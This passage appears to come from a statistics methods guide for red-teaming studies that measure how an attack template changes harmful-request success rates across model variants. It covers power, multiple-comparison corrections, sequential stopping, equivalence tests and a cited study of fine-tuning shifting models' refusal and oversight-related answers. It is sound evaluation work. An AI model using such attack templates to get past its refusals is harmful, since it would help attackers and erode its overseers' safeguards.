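The last column depends on two invented correlations. If the plain and template outcomes on the same prompt and variant have a correlation of 0.3, pairing them lowers v by 30%. If the template's effects on any two variants have a correlation of ρ = 0.2 across prompts, the variances of the deviation and the difference are also multiplied by 1 − ρ, or 0.8, and the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + 11ρ, or 3.2. In a mixed model, the prompts' random slopes account for this correlation between variants. The uncertainty estimate for a claim about other variants or families must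 also include the variation in slopes between them, which extra prompts don't reduce.

An estimate can be smaller than the detectable difference of 18.1 points and still be significant, as long as it reaches the critical value of 1.96 standard errors, or 12.7 points. Lakens (2023), in *Sample Size Justification*, advises researchers to compare this critical value with the smallest effect they care about. If the team cares about a 10-point difference between two variants' effects, an estimate of exactly 10 points would not be significant with independent trials. Detecting a true 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 660 prompts, or about 370 with the shared-prompt correlations. If the team can't run that many, it should state before the study what 200 prompts can detect.

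### The cost of many comparisons

Twelve variants make 66 pairs. If the template has the same effect on all of them and the team tests every pair at the 5% level, it will get 3.3 false positives on average and at least one about 72% of the time.

A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the 66 tests, so each test needs a P value below 0.076%. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.37 standard errors, and the detectable difference for independent trials rises from 18.1 points to about 27. Detecting an 18.1-point difference again would take 2.3 times as many trials.

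Holm's procedure gives the same protection against even one false positive as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. The team sorts its m P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first P value above its limit and treats that one and all larger ones as non-significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the k-th smallest P value with k × 5%/m, finds the largest k that meets its limit, and counts the k smallest P values as significant. For five invented P values, the limits are:

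| P value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 1.8% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| 2.8% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Bonferroni finds one significant result, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a search for candidates that the team will test again. Holm is safer for publicly naming one developer's model as unusually vulnerable, because a 5% false discovery rate doesn't mean that each significant result has only a 5% chance of being false. Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee also assumes independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, and comparisons that share variants don't clearly satisfy either condition.

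In the paper introducing the Python library *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, using their published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction, even with 14,042 questions. Each had an adjusted P value of 6.5%, but would have been significant on its own by the usual formula. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test would probably have separated more of the neighbours.

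Testing a few interactions takes fewer trials than testing many and correcting for all of them. If the team names three in advance, a Bonferroni correction raises the detectable difference only from 18.1 to 21 points, and running a third more trials would offset that increase. The team might compare A3 with its parent A2, for example, to learn whether the safety fine-tune weakened the template. It can still publish the other 63 differences with their intervals, labelled as exploratory. If no particular pair interests the team, it can run one overall test of whether the twelve effects differ, which needs no correction.

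### Estimating power by simulation

Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) explain in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* that formulas fail for these models because power depends on every source of variation, and a mixed model has several. They mention one formula for designs that cross participants with test items, but it covers only a single fixed effect with two levels. One can instead simulate many datasets with a known effect, analyse each as planned, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

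1. Choose an expected success rate for each cell, with the interaction set to the smallest size that would matter. Take the variances of prompt difficulty and prompt slopes from a pilot or an earlier study.
2. Draw a difficulty and a slope for each imaginary prompt. For a claim beyond the twelve variants, draw random shifts for families and variants too.
3. Calculate each trial's success probability and draw a 0 or a 1.
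4. Run the planned analysis, including any correction for multiple comparisons, and record whether the interaction is significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
6. Try other numbers of prompts, responses per prompt and families.
7. Set the interaction to zero and run everything again. The share of significant results is now the false positive rate, which should be close to 5%.

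For one response per prompt and fixed variants, the core looks like this:

```
for study in 1 to 1000:
    for each prompt i:
        draw difficulty u[i] and slope b[i]
    for each prompt i, variant v, condition x (-0.5 or 0.5):
        logodds = level[v] + u[i] + (effect[v] + b[i]) * x
        y[i,v,x] = 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(-logodds)), else 0
    detected[study] = (planned_analysis(y) < 0.05)
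power = mean(detected)
```

With several responses per prompt, the simulation also needs the random intercept for each combination of prompt and cell.

In step 1, the team has to convert its expected average rates to log-odds for a typical prompt. If prompt difficulty has a variance of 3.67, as in Van Doren and Ford's model, average rates of 10% and 30% require log-odds of about −3.3 and −1.3. Converting the rates directly would incorrectly give −2.2 and −0.85.

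In step 7, if the planned analysis uses percentage points, the team has to make the gains equal in points rather than log-odds. Otherwise, it will count correct detections as false positives.

Matuschek and colleagues ran their simulations with and without a real effect, and varied the standard deviation of the random slopes from zero to almost five times the size of the effect. Varying it is sensible for attack studies too, because a pilot estimates slopes poorly. *SimEngine* (2024), which describes an R package for simulations, says that reproducing the correlations in real data is often the hardest part of a simulation.

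If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated studies has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to choose between 200 and 400 prompts, but not between 200 and 205. For a false positive rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a simulated rate of 6% is consistent with a true rate of 5%. *A power analysis framework*, a paper on planning mosquito-control experiments, uses 1,000 simulations as a compromise between precision and computing time.

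The team should first test its simulation program on a design whose power is already known. In *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs*, White simulated a treatment that shifts the outcome by 0.44 standard deviations in one group and has no effect in the other. With 400 people in four equal cells, the power to detect the interaction was about 60%, close to the 59% given by the variance formula for interactions. When the treatment kept half its effect in the second group, power fell to about 20%, which also matches the formula.

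Simulated power estimates can also be checked against real data. Baranger, in *Interaction analyses*, simulated an interaction between anxiety and neuroticism as predictors of stress and found about 80% power with 500 people. Repeatedly drawing 500 people from the real dataset of 1,700 gave about the same figure. This shows that the simulated data resembled the real data, but not that the effect size was right, because both estimates relied on the interaction found in those 1,700 people.

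Several R packages automate the steps. *Package {simr}* (Green and MacLeod, 2026) documents functions that build an artificial mixed model from chosen effects and variances, estimate its power, and plot power across sample sizes. By default, simr runs 1,000 simulations and tests the first fixed effect in the model, which will rarely be the interaction. Its settings for random effects are variances, not standard deviations. Kumle and colleagues also demonstrate mixedpower, which estimates power for all the fixed effects at once. The glmmrBase package, described in *Generalised Linear Mixed Model Specification, Analysis, Fitting, and Optimal Design in R* (2023), calculates approximate power directly from the model without simulating, so it is useful for narrowing down the options.

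### What to take from a pilot

A pilot's observed effect is a poor basis for choosing the sample size. Suppose the true interaction between two variants is 10 points and the team runs a pilot with 50 independent trials in each of the four cells. The pilot's estimate has a standard error of 13 points, so there is a 22% chance that it is zero or has the wrong sign. An estimate of 20 points would also be unsurprising, and the formula would then give 165 trials per cell instead of 660, leaving the main study with 29% power instead of 80%.

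Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, describe a further problem they call follow-up bias. Researchers tend to continue only when the pilot suggests a feasible sample size, which happens when the pilot overestimates the effect. If this team continues only when it needs at most 400 trials per cell, the pilot has to show an interaction of at least 12.8 points. About 41% of pilots would pass, and their estimates would average 22 points, more than twice the true interaction.

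Simonsohn (2013) points out in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* that published effects have the same weakness if journals prefer significant results. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives an example in which an earlier study reports an effect of 1.34 standard deviations when the true effect is 0.5. A researcher who uses the larger figure to plan for 80% power recruits 20 people and gets only 19% power. Kumle and colleagues reduce published effects by 15% in their tutorial as a simple precaution. That is far too little for an interaction from a study with 10% power, where significant estimates average over three times the true value.

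A pilot is better used to estimate the variances, while the team chooses the effect size on practical grounds. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise lists outcome variability and the correlation within clusters among the quantities a pilot should measure. A pilot can also reveal a broken template, a judge that misclassifies refusals or a variant that cuts off its answers.

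Even the variances are uncertain. If 11 of 50 pilot prompts are discordant between A2 and B2, the estimated share is 22%, and detecting an 8-point difference requires 268 prompts. The true share could easily be higher. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* examines raising a pilot's standard deviation so that the main study has enough power with 80% confidence. The equivalent here is to plan for the upper 80% confidence limit of the discordant share, about 27%, which requires roughly 330 prompts. Most studies planned this way will be larger than necessary, by up to 50% after a small pilot.

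### Stopping before the last prompt

Checking the results during a study and stopping as soon as they are significant inflates the false positive rate. Lakens (2014), in *data peeking without p hacking*, simulated studies with no true effect and three looks at the data, each at the 5% level. Of these studies, 10.7% reached significance at one of the looks. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result eventually appears even if the two models are identical.

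A group sequential design makes such checks valid by using a stricter threshold. The team fixes the number of checks in advance. For three equally spaced checks, the Pocock method requires a P value below 2.21% at each, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

For the 8-point difference between A2 and B2, a fixed design needs 268 shared prompts. With three Pocock looks, the maximum rises by about 17%, to 313, and the team checks the results after each batch of about 104. If the true difference is 8 points, the team has a 29% chance of stopping after the first batch and a 31% chance of stopping after the second, and uses about 220 prompts on average. If there is no difference, the team usually runs all 313, more than the fixed design needs. A rule for stopping when the test looks unlikely to detect a difference can reduce that number, but the team has to include the rule in the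 power calculation.

The team should draw each batch at random from all the prompts and run every prompt in it on both variants. If the fraud requests all come first, a study that stops early compares the variants only on fraud. Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated difference, because the studies that stop are those whose early differences were unusually large. The team should report the planned design and use an interval that accounts for its stopping rule.

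*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to model evaluation using gsDesign, an R package from clinical trials. On a leaderboard of 206 models that accept images, stopping once the interval for a score was within ±2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. That saving depends on a very large benchmark. With 200 trials, a success rate near 30% has an interval of about ±6 points, so this rule would never stop the running example early. The paper also omits the correction for comparing many pairs of models, which an attack study with several planned interactions would still need.

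A team that wants to check results after every prompt needs a different method. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. They remain valid whenever the team stops. Hsu and Shekhar also tried choosing questions adaptively, based on earlier models' results, but choosing at random sometimes worked better. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) converts an ordinary fixed-size test into one that allows continuous checking. For a study with 200 prompts, three planned looks are simpler and probably provide most of the savings possible from early stopping.

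### Claiming that there is no meaningful difference

To show that a fine-tune did not make A3 easier to attack than A2, a developer can use an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any difference large enough to matter. A non-significant difference alone does not rule one out.

The team first chooses a margin, say ±5 points. It then tests whether the difference is above −5 and whether it is below +5, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test allows 5% on one side.)

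If the true difference is zero, the number of prompts for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × variance/margin² = 8.56 × variance/margin².

If A2 and A3 have different outcomes on 22% of prompts, the team needs about 750 shared prompts to establish that their success rates are within 5 points. To establish that the interaction between two variants is within the same margin of zero, using independent trials, the team needs about 2,880 trials per cell. With 200 trials per cell, the 90% interval is about ±10.7 points, so even an observed interaction of zero would not establish that the true interaction is within 10 points of zero.

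The team must choose the margin before seeing the results, based on what difference matters in practice. Otherwise it can always pick one just wider than its interval. The margin must also suit the baseline rate. Plain requests to D1 succeed 2% of the time, so a 5-point margin would treat a rise to 6% as no meaningful change, even though attackers would succeed three times as often. A margin on the ratio of the two rates would suit D1 better but need many more prompts.

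### Checking the whole procedure on known cases

The power calculations assume that the experiment measures what the team thinks it measures. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a way to test this that is based on how laboratories check a scale. The instrument is meant to detect whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour, including its refusal of harmful requests. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, and on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench.

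In a null test, every version of a model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. Across 40 versions and three sets of questions, 3 of the 120 intervals excluded zero, when 6 were expected.

A procedure that never detects anything would also pass the null test, so Kaplan added positive controls, which are models with a change the procedure should detect. He fine-tuned both models on medical advice in which a known share of the answers was subtly harmful. He compared each with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. With reasoning on, Qwen's share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 12 percentage points lower after training on entirely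 harmful advice.

Qwen appeared almost unchanged after fine-tuning on data that was three-quarters harmful advice. Its score differed by −1.2 points, and the 90% interval excluded changes larger than 3 points. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same fine-tuned model scored 30 points lower. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the settings tested, and attack studies of reasoning models should test them with reasoning on and off.

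Kaplan reports a minimum detectable drift, equal to 2.8 standard errors, for each kind of comparison. It was about 3 points for self-interest with Qwen's reasoning on, but 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests, because there were only 35 of them and no rewordings. A reference margin of ±5 points guided his planning, but he acknowledges that he did not formally fix it before the measurements, so the bounds are not equivalence tests with a preset margin, though they are still informative.

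The null test can't reveal every problem. If a judge's error rates stay constant, a real change looks smaller than it is, because the observed difference is J times the true one, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Kaplan's argument that constant errors cancel holds when the true rate stays the same. The classifier of medical advice caught 77% of answers known to be harmful and had no false positives in the same check, so it would show a true increase of 50 points as about 38. The null test would miss this because two samples from an unchanged model would still agree. It would also miss variation between servers if both samples came from the same one, and the unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to 3 points between servers.

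In the running example, the team could send all 200 prompts to A1 twice under each condition and treat the two runs as different variants. The interaction between run and condition should be close to zero. For a positive control, the team could include a copy of one variant with its refusal behaviour removed, which should comply with far more plain requests. If the judge doesn't record a large increase in compliance, the team should fix the judge before running the remaining trials.

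### What to fix first and what to publish

Before the first trial, the team should write a dated plan that settles every choice it might otherwise make after seeing the results:

- the exact models, prompts, template, sampling settings and reasoning settings, and the number of attempts
- the success criterion, the judge and its instructions, and how many responses people will label
- the main effect and the few interactions to test, the scale for each, and the smallest effect or equivalence margin that matters
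- the number of prompts and repeats, the calculation behind them, and any planned looks at the data
- the analysis, the correction for multiple comparisons, and the treatment of related prompts
- the treatment of errors, empty responses and responses that hit the length limit

The last item can change the result. Kaplan's main experiments discarded responses in which Qwen used up its token limit while reasoning, and asked again. A later experiment cut the reasoning short and still collected an answer. Those runs appeared somewhat more affected by the harmful training, so discarding them may have hidden part of that effect.

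The team can still run analyses outside the plan if it labels them exploratory. If a provider withdraws D3 halfway through, for example, the team should record when it learned of this and how the analysis changed.

The most useful thing to publish is the table of individual outcomes, with one row per trial. Each row gives the prompt, its group of related prompts, the variant and its version, the family, the condition, the repeat number, the date and the verdict. Other researchers can't calculate a paired interval, cluster related prompts or test a different interaction from the success rates for the 24 cells alone. evalci takes a similar table, with columns for the item, model, score and repeat, and can run paired tests, calculate clustered intervals and apply Holm corrections. Its McNemar test uses the exact and continuity-corrected versions, which Fagerland and colleagues advise against.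 To test an interaction, the team could enter each variant's change on a prompt (−1, 0 or 1) as its score and choose the permutation test.

The paper should also give the success rate and number of trials in every cell, the interval for each planned effect, the result of the null test and the judge's error rates for each variant. Harmful responses may be too dangerous to release in full. Kaplan published the code and the scores for each reply, and offers most of the text to researchers under an agreement. An attack study can do the same and replace sensitive prompts with ID codes, so that readers can still match outcomes across models.
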